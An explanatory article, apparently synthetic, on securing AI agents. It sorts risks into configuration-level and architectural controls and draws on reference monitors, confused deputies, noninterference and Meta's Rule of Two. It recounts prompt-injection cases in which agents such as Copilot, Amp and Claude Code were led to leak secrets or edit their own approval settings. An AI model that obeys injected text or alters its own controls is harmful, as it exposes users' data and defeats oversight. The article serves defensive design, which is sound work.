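# Architectural and configuration-level controls for AI agent risks: how to decide which a risk needs

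## What architecture and configuration mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, runs a shell command or sends a message. These tools let an agent leak a file, delete a record or email the wrong person, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot do by itself. The people who build and run agents limit these risks mainly through configuration and architecture. Configuration means changing settings that the software already enforces, such as permissions and network rules. Architecture means changing the structure of the software, which consists of its components and the paths data takes between them. The right settings remove some risks, but others persist under every setting that leaves the agent useful, and only a different structure removes them.

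### One turn of an agent

A user might ask an email assistant to summarize today's mail and reply to anything urgent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens after such a request in agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and works with local files, email and a command shell.

The message first reaches a gateway, which checks whether its sender may talk to the agent. Next the runtime, the ordinary software around the model, collects the conversation history, relevant notes from memory (files kept from one session to the next) and descriptions of the available tools. It combines these with the message into a single text, the context, which is the model's only input.

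The runtime sends the context to the model and gets text back. If that text contains a tool call, say a mailbox search with today's date as its argument, the runtime parses the call and executes it. The runtime or the tool, not the model, accesses the mailbox, using credentials such as an access token that the user granted at setup. The runtime then appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

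If C(n) is the context at step n, x(n) the model's output and r(n) the result of any tool call in that output, then C(n+1) = C(n) + x(n) + r(n), where the plus sign means appending. An email from a stranger enters the context as part of some r(n), and the model computes every later output, including tool calls, from a text that contains the stranger's words. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

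Ordinary code runs between the model's output and the tool's execution. A check in that code is an enforcement point, which is a component outside the model that inspects an action before it takes effect and can refuse it, no matter what led the model to produce it.

### Three kinds of control

A configuration-level control is a restriction made by setting values that the system already reads and enforces. Suppose the email assistant's send tool has a list of permitted recipient domains. If an administrator enters only the company's domain, the tool will reject messages to addresses at any other domain.

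An architectural control adds or rearranges components, data flows or trust boundaries. For example, a developer could split the same assistant into two parts. One part reads incoming mail and has no tools, and the other can send mail but receives only fixed fields, such as the sender, the date and a yes-or-no urgency flag. Changing the original assistant's settings could not produce this split.

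A model-level control is meant to make the model itself behave safely, through training or instructions. The usual example is a standing instruction to ignore any commands found inside emails. If the model produces a forbidden call anyway, the runtime executes it. The instruction is therefore not a configuration-level control, though people easily mistake it for one because it is typed into a settings page or a file. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, instruction files often contain such security guidance, and later text in the context can override it. Training has a similar weakness. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model never to do something as giving a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the input and the surrounding context.

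### Mechanism and policy

The distinction between settings and structure long predates language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hydra, an experimental operating system whose kernel (the privileged core) supplied mechanisms and left most policies to programs outside it. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) gives file access as an example. The kernel had one mechanism that made it possible to withdraw other people's access to a file and another that prevented withdrawal. It had no built-in rule that a file's creator may withdraw access, so users could build whichever rule they wanted from the two mechanisms. Levin and colleagues, also writing in 1975, described the kernel as almost entirely mechanisms, with a little policy to share the hardware fairly.

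In these terms, configuring an agent means choosing a policy, and changing its architecture means supplying a mechanism. Cohen and Jefferson also pointed out that the available mechanisms largely determine which policies are possible. For example, their own system, Hydra, could revoke access to a file, but they wrote that revoking access to all the information other programs had derived from the file was a very different problem. The same limit applies to an email assistant. An administrator can withdraw its permission to read a mailbox, but that doesn't remove mail it has already copied into its context or memory.

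So whether a control is architectural or a matter of configuration depends on the product. Network filtering, for example, limits the hosts an agent can contact. Pirch and colleagues found it fully present in NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protective outer layer. IronClaw, an agent designed around security, had it in part, as a list of permitted web addresses for tools. OpenClaw and Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, had none. An operator can therefore limit the hosts through a setting in NemoClaw, but would have to add a component, such as a firewall, to do the same for Nanobot. None of the four agents had a mechanism for giving each tool call its own isolated context, so no operator could switch it on.

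Web security has a similar split. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a ranked list of the most serious web application risks. OWASP's *A04:2021* (2021) introduced "insecure design" as a new category for flaws in design and architecture. OWASP's *Insecure Design* separates these flaws from coding errors because perfect implementation cannot repair an insecure design, since nobody created the controls it needed. "Security misconfiguration" covers systems set up wrongly. myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*, which reproduces OWASP's description, lists unchanged default passwords, unnecessary open ports and cloud storage open to the internet.

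The current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) moves misconfiguration up from fifth place to second and insecure design down from fourth to sixth. OWASP links misconfiguration's rise to the growing share of application behaviour that depends on configuration. The ranking doesn't show that design matters less, because OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly reflect what the industry can test automatically, and a scanner finds a default password far more easily than a missing trust boundary. The two categories also overlap. OWASP's advice against misconfiguration includes a segmented application architecture, which is a design measure, and joint guidance from six national cyber agencies puts design and configuration risks for agents in a single category.

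### The reference monitor

Both kinds of control depend on a component that can block an action. Security engineers have long used the reference monitor as the standard for such a component. It must check every attempt to reach a protected resource and block those that the policy forbids. The programs it restrains must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for someone to verify.

A language model makes a poor reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a probabilistic monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better, because they search for inputs that work and then reuse them.

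Ordinary code can also fail the standard. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent that kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file. Malicious text led the agent to add the attacker's commands to that list. The runtime enforced the list correctly, but the agent was able to edit it. A setting protects against a hijacked agent only if the agent cannot change it. This is hard to arrange in many current agents because the model's interface, tool execution, memory management and file access often all run with the same privileges, as Pirch and colleagues found.

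### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A program can also do damage while every permission check works as intended. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

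The user had no right to access that file, and the compiler contained no malicious code. The compiler had authority from both its own permission and the user's, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. It was a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party can get to misuse its authority.

Hardy's example matters for sorting risks because a configuration change caused the problem, but configuration offered no good fix. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when somebody added a permission. Without that permission, the compiler could not record statistics. Extra restrictions on opening files broke legitimate programs, and extra exceptions created new security holes, until the rule for opening a file needed fourteen logical operators. The engineers then added a way for the compiler to choose between its two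 authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred to redesign the system around capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, though his company had its own such system, KeyKOS.

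An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it holds its user's authority and reads text written by other people. Prompt injection is text in untrusted input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Untrusted input is anything that someone other than the operator or the user may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its user's email. An attacker who could not read the victim's mailbox sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot for a summary, Copilot followed the prompt and looked for sensitive information, encoded it invisibly and put it inside a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

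### Why prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection

Security engineers new to prompt injection often compare it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Parameterised queries are a structural cure for SQL injection. The developer sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

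That cure works because a database treats commands and data as different things, whereas a language model receives one sequence of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives that sentence in the same sequence as the recruiter's request. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, mark the parts of the context that are data, or run a detector for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder, but they all try to add a distinction between commands and data to a technology that has none. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

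A designer should therefore assume that an attacker can get the model to call any tool it has, and should limit the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. David C cites a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

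David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", which is weaker than a proof of impossibility, and the reasoning concerns current models. Somebody may yet build a model that reliably separates instructions from data, which Christodorescu and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also identify a difficulty that the comparison with databases leaves out. Agents are useful partly because they take new instructions from what they read. For example, a tool's documentation has to influence an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's own message would be safer but often useless. An attack differs from a legitimate adjustment in who wrote the text and how much it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about who wrote what. Whether or not a cure eventually arrives,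 no current model offers a guarantee against prompt injection, so anyone securing an agent today has to get that guarantee from outside the model.

### What depends on the sorting

Limits outside the model can be settings or redesigns, and the choice determines who has to act. An operator can tighten a permission without help, often within the hour. A redesign usually needs the developer or vendor, and takes longer because the software must be built, tested and released. Vendors could do some of the hardening themselves by shipping products in a locked-down state, but until they do, as Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* notes, it remains the job of the organisations that use the products.

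Configuration changes and redesigns also have different drawbacks. A tighter setting is easy to apply but removes function. The assistant that can write only to company addresses, for example, cannot answer a customer. A redesign may keep more of the function but takes engineering work, and Pirch and colleagues describe retrofitting security into an existing agent as difficult and error-prone. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* states, without giving figures, that most real-world failures of high-risk AI systems originate in the code that connects the parts and not in the model. If so, buying a better model will often leave in place the flaws that take the most work to fix.

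Settings are also less durable, because someone can switch them off. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the code editor Cursor that used a malicious support ticket to leak secrets from a developer's machine. It worked only where the developer had disabled approval for the relevant tool or turned on a mode that runs actions with few confirmations. A structural separation has no such switch, although errors in its code can still defeat it.

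Confusing architectural and configuration-level risks causes problems in both directions. A team that treats a missing setting as a design flaw may wait months for a release when it could have closed the hole the same day. Treating a design flaw as a missing setting is a harder mistake to notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but not before running the network command ping. In an attack that Christodorescu and colleagues recount, hidden text in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of a web address, and the lookup of that address carried the keys to the attacker. Requiring approval for ping closes that route, but the agent still reads untrusted files, holds secrets and can run other commands that look up addresses.

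## Five questions that sort a risk

A team that reviewed only Claude Code's approval setting for ping would have missed most of what made that attack possible, so sorting a risk starts with an inventory of the whole agent.

### The inventory

The inventory lists the agent's tools, credentials, data sources and enforcement points, and who can change each setting.

For each tool, it records which arguments the model fills in, because a send tool with one fixed recipient is less dangerous than one that accepts any address. It also records what the tool can trigger. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent that runs in a sandbox (a confined environment with limited access) but can start automated build and release jobs. Those jobs run outside the sandbox with production credentials, so the agent can use them to do things it cannot do directly.

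Agents often hold more credentials than anyone meant to give them. For example, keys stored in a machine's environment variables are available to every command that runs there, even if it doesn't need them. Goel calls this inherited access "ambient authority."

The important fact about a data source is who can write to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides sources into authenticated ones, such as a logged-in user, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages. It also graphs which sources may access or influence which others. In its example of a cooking assistant, the user and the pantry database are authenticated and recipe blogs are not. Memory counts as a data source too, because an agent can copy a stranger's text into its notes and read it back in a later session.

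For each enforcement point, the inventory records which actions it can block and what information it receives. Both depend on where the enforcement point sits, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. A check on tool calls can stop an agent from running a build script, but it can't control which files the script opens once running, whereas a check in the operating system can.

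The last column, which lists who can change each setting, should include the agent wherever it can write to the file that holds the setting.

### Writing a risk as a path

"Prompt injection" is too broad a label to sort, because a setting may stop one injection and do nothing about another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, write each risk as a path from an entry point, where outside text comes in, to a security-critical operation, such as running a command. For the email assistant, one path is:

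stranger's email → mail-reading tool → context → model → send tool → attacker's mailbox

If the assistant can also delete mail, the same email starts another path:

stranger's email → mail-reading tool → context → model → delete tool → user's mailbox

A list of permitted recipient domains blocks the leak to the attacker but does not prevent the deletion, so the two paths need separate answers even though they start with the same message.

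Some paths involve no attacker and start with a user's ordinary request. Goel gave an agent a job that required only reading and writing files, and in four of ten runs it used the command shell anyway.

### Tools that help with the inventory

Two auditing tools can do part of this work. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner that examines an agent's code and configuration files without running the agent. It reports tool functions that pass text from the model to dangerous operations, such as executing the text as code. It also reports user text pasted into system prompts, credentials left in files, and excessive operating-system privileges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and the scanner checks MCP configuration files for overly broad file access and servers from unverified sources.

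Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively. Zhang and colleagues built both Agent Audit and the benchmark, so the scanner may perform worse on unfamiliar code. It follows data only within a single function and works mainly on Python.

AgentLens, Lv and colleagues' system, also runs the agent. It maps the agent's components, marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards on the map, and derives paths from entry points to critical operations. A language model then writes an attack for each path and delivers it over several turns of a realistic task. In five widely used coding agents, AgentLens derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent.

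Running the agent exposed many more vulnerabilities. On Langflow, a tool for building agents, Lv and colleagues confirmed 11 vulnerabilities with AgentLens, which runs the agent, and none with Agent Audit, whose findings included dummy keys in test files. On Aider, a coding agent, they confirmed 8 with AgentLens and 3 with Agent Audit. AgentLens still missed 5 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, so an audit that finds nothing does not show that an agent is safe.

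Neither tool identifies what kind of control a finding needs. One of the published flaws that AgentLens found in the coding agent Roo-Code let patches change files outside the project folder. A check on file paths would stop that, but it wouldn't stop another of the flaws, in which Roo-Code followed instructions hidden in the comments of code it had retrieved.

### The list

Five questions sort a path, in this order:

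1. Can something outside the model refuse the action?
2. Does it have enough information to tell the bad action from the good one?
3. Does the safe setting leave the task possible?
4. Is the setting out of reach of the agent and of whoever writes what it reads?
5. Is the remaining risk tolerable under repeated attempts?

Configuration is enough for a path if the answer to all five questions is yes. Otherwise, the options are to redesign the agent, drop the capability or not deploy. No standard prescribes this list or its order, and different work supports each question. The order saves effort because you have to establish that a check exists before you can judge whether it is well informed.

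### Can something outside the model refuse the action?

A database login with read-only rights passes. If the model outputs a command to delete a table, the database rejects it, whatever text led to the command.

One question is whether the agent can act without going through the control. A payment agent with a policy-checking tool and a standing instruction to call it before every payment fails this test, because the model can produce a payment without calling the tool first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent is supposed to call the policy engine but can skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing through the engine.

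A developer could turn the payment agent's checker into an enforcement point by moving it into the runtime, between the model's output and the payment tool. This is a configuration change in runtimes that already have a place to attach such a check, but requires new code in others.

### Does it have enough information?

A check that handles each tool call separately can enforce a list of permitted recipient domains, because the address is in the call. It can't enforce the rule "run the tests before committing code", because a commit command doesn't show whether the tests ran. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes an enforcement system for coding agents, identifies this lack of stored state as a weakness of checks on individual tool calls.

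Storing the history of calls solves the problem of the tests, but some rules need more than history. Siu and colleagues give the example of deleting a particular file, which is legitimate if the user asked for it and a violation if the instruction came from a document. To distinguish these cases, a check needs information about which input caused the action, and nobody can read that directly from a neural network.

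Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. A run is the sequence of steps in one execution. Schneider showed that the monitor can enforce a policy only if there is a yes-or-no test on runs that meets three conditions:

- The system satisfies the policy exactly when every one of its runs passes the test.
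- If a run has failed after finitely many steps, every continuation of it fails too.
- If a run fails, it has already failed after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which forbid some bad event from ever happening. Access control is one, because a monitor can recognise a bad run when the program attempts a forbidden operation. "No message may go out after the program has read a file" is another, and its monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for such a monitor to exist, as some safety properties have none.

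"Untrusted text must not influence this payment" is the kind of requirement security researchers call noninterference. It is not a safety property, because checking it requires comparing the run with another one to see what the agent would have paid if the text had been different. In its original form, noninterference says that commands from users with high security clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe.

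Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named the wider class. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce, so it can compare runs with each other. For payments, noninterference can be written as follows, where T is the set of the agent's possible runs:

for all t and t′ in T: if trusted(t) = trusted(t′), then pay(t) = pay(t′)

Here trusted(t) stands for the trusted inputs of run t and pay(t) for the payments made in it. The model's random choices must count as trusted inputs, because otherwise two runs could differ by chance without an attack. The formula compares two runs, t and t′, but a monitor has only the run in progress.

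*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly defines an agent's security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that behaves the same way except that it never makes the injected requests.

### A worked example: the bill that asks for money

In one task from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack, a banking assistant reads a bill containing an instruction to pay the attacker as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses this case to study what a monitor can guarantee. A simplified version of the task shows why a rule on tool names and arguments is not enough.

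Suppose the assistant has one tool that reads bills and another, pay(payee, amount), that sends money. The attacker is a builder the user sometimes pays.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay the builder 40 | Summarise this month's bills |
| Text read before the payment | None | A bill that says to pay the builder 40 |
| Tool call | pay(builder, 40) | pay(builder, 40) |
| Correct decision | Allow | Refuse |

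A rule that depends only on the tool's name and arguments gets the same input in both runs, so it must return the same result. It either blocks the payment the user asked for or allows the attacker's. A lower spending limit reduces the possible loss but does not help tell the two runs apart.

Source labels provide the missing information. The runtime keeps one bit for the session, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent calls a tool that may return untrusted text. The rule blocks every payment while the bit is 1, so it allows run A and blocks run B. This is Schneider's two-state monitor with "read a bill" in place of "read a file" and "pay" in place of "send a message".

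The rule also guarantees noninterference within the session. It allows payments only before any untrusted text enters the context, so that text cannot affect them. This holds even in agents that mix trusted and untrusted text in one context, because the bit labels the whole context.

The guarantee holds only if denial begins by the time untrusted content can affect the agent and lasts at least as long as the effect does (*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*). A filter that sets the bit only when it recognises a suspicious sentence would break this condition, and so would resetting the bit while the bill was still in the context. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* calls a rule like this a fence. In one version, the agent gets its tools back only in a fresh session, but even that is unsafe if the agent has saved the bill's text to memory, unless reading memory also sets the bit.

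Real systems use finer labels than a single bit. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a runtime that tracks the sensitivity of the data an agent has accessed and checks that record before each tool call. The runtime can tighten restrictions during a session but never loosen them.

A monitor can enforce the fence because the fence is stricter than noninterference, but the fence also blocks harmless payments. If the user asks for a summary of the bills and then, in the same session, tells the assistant to pay the rent, the fence blocks the rent payment. Schneider warns more generally that a stricter policy may forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case forbids all of them.

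A request to pay the electricity bill is harder to handle because the bill contains the amount, so it has to influence the payment. Full noninterference would make the task impossible. The user wants the bill to have only limited influence. For example, it might set the amount, but only below a cap and only for a payment to a known supplier. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* also covers two looser rules that could help, a limit on the number of payments and user approval for one exact payment.

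A label also helps only if the runtime can assign it correctly. Ordinary code can record whether the agent has called the bill-reading tool. But *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that some policies depend on unreliable judgements, such as whether a message contains personal information. If a classifier gets that judgement wrong, the monitor enforces the wrong decision.

### Does the safe setting leave the task possible?

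Goel tested security and usefulness together in a small experiment. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, and had tools for files, shell commands, web requests and build jobs. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple mitigation.

Removing secrets from the environment variables cut unsafe runs from ten out of ten to none, and the agent completed its task every time. Shortening the list of permitted tools cut unsafe runs from four to none, but completed tasks fell from seven to six, a difference that could easily be chance. Goel's measure is still the sensible one, which is to run the agent's ordinary tasks with the setting on and count how many it finishes.

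A research agent has to find and read pages that nobody listed in advance, so a list of permitted websites tight enough to stop leaks also stops the research. McKerchar describes this conflict in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, and adds that every new integration means more maintenance of the list. McKerchar considers the dangerous combination of abilities in many agents "the architectural cost of usefulness" rather than a misconfiguration.

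The answer depends on the scope of the task. If the research agent only has to search a company's own documentation, a short list works well. Narrowing the task is a legitimate way to change the answer from no to yes, provided the agent's users accept the narrower version.

### Is the setting out of reach?

The settings file that Amp could edit, described earlier, fails this question. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* studies the same kind of attack, in which hidden text in a source file gets the agent to change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise deny.

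A network allow list passes if it is kept in a repository where the agent can propose changes but only a person can merge them. McKerchar recommends this for tool definitions, credentials and network rules, arguing that any change to an agent's own controls is a high-privilege action. The software that enforces the list has to read the merged version, and the agent must not hold a credential that lets it merge changes.

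The people who write what the agent reads can sometimes alter the data a setting relies on, and so change what it allows without editing the settings file. Suppose an assistant may send mail only to the user's contacts, and the mail program automatically adds every new correspondent. An attacker could then become a permitted recipient by sending one email, even though the rule is unchanged and the agent cannot edit it.

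### Is the remaining risk tolerable under repeated attempts?

An email assistant that can write only to company addresses may pass. A hijacked assistant could still send misleading messages to colleagues, and an attacker could try again every day. But repeated attempts would not get a message outside the company, and a daily limit would cap the number of misleading messages. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a business decision.

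In Goel's experiment, content filtering only reduced the share of runs in which the agent followed injected instructions from nine in ten to five in ten. An attacker who can send several emails would soon get through.

Filters that do well in tests can still fail against attackers who adapt to them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

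*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, 2026) simulates the same problem. Against a persistent adaptive attacker, every combination of model-based guardrails eventually failed in every case, while a monitor tied to the user's task allowed no severe actions. These results depend partly on an assumed rule for how fast guardrails wear down, so they illustrate the argument rather than measure real systems. Even with the monitor, which is a deterministic control, some minor harm remained to be tolerated, averaging 0.69 on a ten-point scale.

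### After a no

The repair depends on which question the risk fails. If nothing can block an action, the system needs an enforcement point. If a check lacks information, it needs stored history or source labels. If the safe setting prevents the agent from doing its task, the developer can split the agent so that the part reading untrusted text has no dangerous tools. If the agent can change a setting, that setting has to move somewhere the agent cannot write.

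Dropping the capability often takes less work than any of these. For instance, the banking assistant could prepare a payment form and leave the user to submit it in the bank's own app. The product should not be deployed if the remaining risk is intolerable and the capability is its main purpose.

The questions apply again after an agent is redesigned, because the new components have settings too. For example, an email assistant split into a reader and a sender is only as safe as the rule that limits which fields pass from the reader to the sender.

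### The Rule of Two as a fast screen

Going through every path takes time, and a simpler test can show which agents need it most urgently. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, meaning human approval or some other reliable form of validation.

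Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could get it to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by restricting any one of these abilities. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

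The rule draws on two earlier ideas. The first is a 2019 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*, that programmers working on the Chromium browser should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The second is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

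The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's version adds state changes, so it also covers attacks that cause an agent to delete files or make purchases.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to its original diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state could do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer now has to judge which systems are sensitive before counting the properties.

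Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of injection, such as a misleading answer. It adds that the rule's safeguards can fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

Counting by session creates another gap. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access and no sensitive data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. Any text injected before the switch stays in the context. Disabling communication stops a leak, but the agent could still damage the internal systems unless the switch also blocks changes to them. Memory can also carry injected text into later sessions. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session.

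The screen works best for deciding where to look first. An agent with all three properties needs the five questions applied to every path from untrusted text to an important action. An agent with two still needs them for risks the screen leaves out. For example, a coding agent that reads only trusted files could delete a production database by mistake.

### Other ways of sorting

Sorting risks by who can make the change helps assign work. Willison notes that application developers can adopt designs that stop untrusted text from triggering consequential actions, but users who combine ready-made tools cannot. He advises those users to avoid the lethal trifecta altogether. But this method puts the same flaw in different categories for different people, and it does not show which control would work.

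Another method sorts by stage in the life cycle. Zhang and colleagues separate scans before deployment from filters that act on live requests, and treat the two as complementary. This helps with scheduling, because a team can scan configuration files automatically with every new version. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes that a rule that depends on an agent's earlier steps can only be enforced while the agent runs. But the stage doesn't show whether a risk needs an architectural or a configuration control. A single scan before deployment can find both an overly broad permission, which the operator can narrow in a settings file, and a tool that executes the model's text as code, which needs rewriting.

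A third question is whether a wrapper, an outer layer that restricts an agent without changing its code, is enough. McKerchar comes close to asking this when describing three lines of defence: preventing injection, separating components inside the agent, and containing the damage from outside on the assumption that attackers will compromise the model. McKerchar recommends that security teams focus on containment for now, because no mainstream coding agent had adopted the stronger internal designs when the article appeared.

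The wrapper test is the most useful of these for an operator who cannot change the agent, and it combines well with the five questions. ActPlane, for example, keeps labels for a whole session at the operating-system level, so it can enforce "tests before commit" on an agent whose own checks keep no history. The operator gets the missing history without waiting for the vendor. But a wrapper cannot split one shared context into trusted and untrusted parts. If a task requires the agent to read a stranger's text and then act on the user's own instructions in the same session, labelling the whole session will block the task, and the operator needs a different agent.

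## Settings that enforce: permissions, network limits and sandboxes

A setting can stop an action only through the component that enforces it. For agents, that component may be the runtime, an outside service, the network or the operating system, and each has different information about what the agent is doing.

### Tools and their arguments

The simplest setting is a list of the tools an agent may call. The runtime enforces it by refusing to execute calls to any other tool. Leaving a tool's description out of the context is not enough, because the model can still produce the call. If an operator removes the delete tool from an email assistant's list, the runtime blocks every call to it, no matter who wrote the text that prompted the call, so the assistant also can't delete email when the user asks.

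A tool list doesn't restrict the arguments an agent passes to a tool, so it does little to limit general-purpose tools. A list that permits a command shell, for example, also lets the agent use that shell to delete files, contact web servers and start other programs.

Limits on arguments are finer. Before a call runs, the runtime or the tool checks its values against a rule, such as a maximum payment or a set of recipient domains. This works well for short structured values like addresses, amounts and file paths, but badly for free text. A rule can fix the recipient of a message but can't reliably detect a secret in the body. Shell commands are also hard to limit, because the same operation can usually be written in many ways, and a pattern that blocks some of them will miss others. Argument limits also require somebody to know the legitimate values in advance, and a wrong guess blocks a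 legitimate call.

### Credentials

When an agent has a narrow or read-only credential, the service that holds the data enforces the credential's limits. The limits therefore apply however the agent reaches the service, whether through its official tool or a script it has written. They fail only if the agent can find a broader credential.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six national cyber agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, gives examples of agents whose credentials are too broad. One is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the user who asked. Another is an update agent with write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. A credential limited to the folders that patches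 change would have prevented the deletion.

A credential works the same way whatever the agent uses it for. A read-only login keeps a hijacked agent from damaging a database, but the agent can still read all the records the login covers and try to leak them through another tool. Narrow credentials also take work to maintain because each agent or task needs its own, and some services offer only coarse permissions.

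### Network limits and sandboxes

An outbound network allow list specifies the hosts an agent's machine may contact. A firewall or similar network component enforces it, so the list also covers scripts and programs that the agent starts. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (June 2024) describes such a setup for research computers. OpenAI denied outbound traffic by default, listed the authorised destinations, and kept the list short by using private links to its suppliers where it could.

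The list of permitted hosts blocks direct leaks to any other host. But a firewall can normally read only the destination of an encrypted connection, not its contents, so data can still leak through a permitted site where anyone can post or upload. Name lookups need to be restricted separately because a lookup can itself carry data, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. The list mostly hinders agents that have to find new sites.

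A sandbox limits which files, devices and network connections the agent's processes can use. These limits also apply to what a script does once it is running. The operating system usually enforces them. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which handles a program's requests to the operating system in a separate kernel, so that the program has less contact with the machine's real kernel.

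A sandbox doesn't prevent effects outside it. If the agent can send mail from inside the sandbox, the message still arrives, and the build jobs in Goel's example still run outside with production credentials. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything the operator has put inside, including secrets. The agent can't use programs, files and services that remain outside, and each one the operator makes available again is another that a hijacked agent can use.

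### Spending and step limits

The runtime can stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, and a payment service or model provider can cap the agent's spending. These limits deal with runaway loops and with sponge attacks, which deliberately use up computing power, memory or paid calls. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a runaway loop with no attacker, in which agents keep replanning and handing each other ambiguous subtasks until resources run short.

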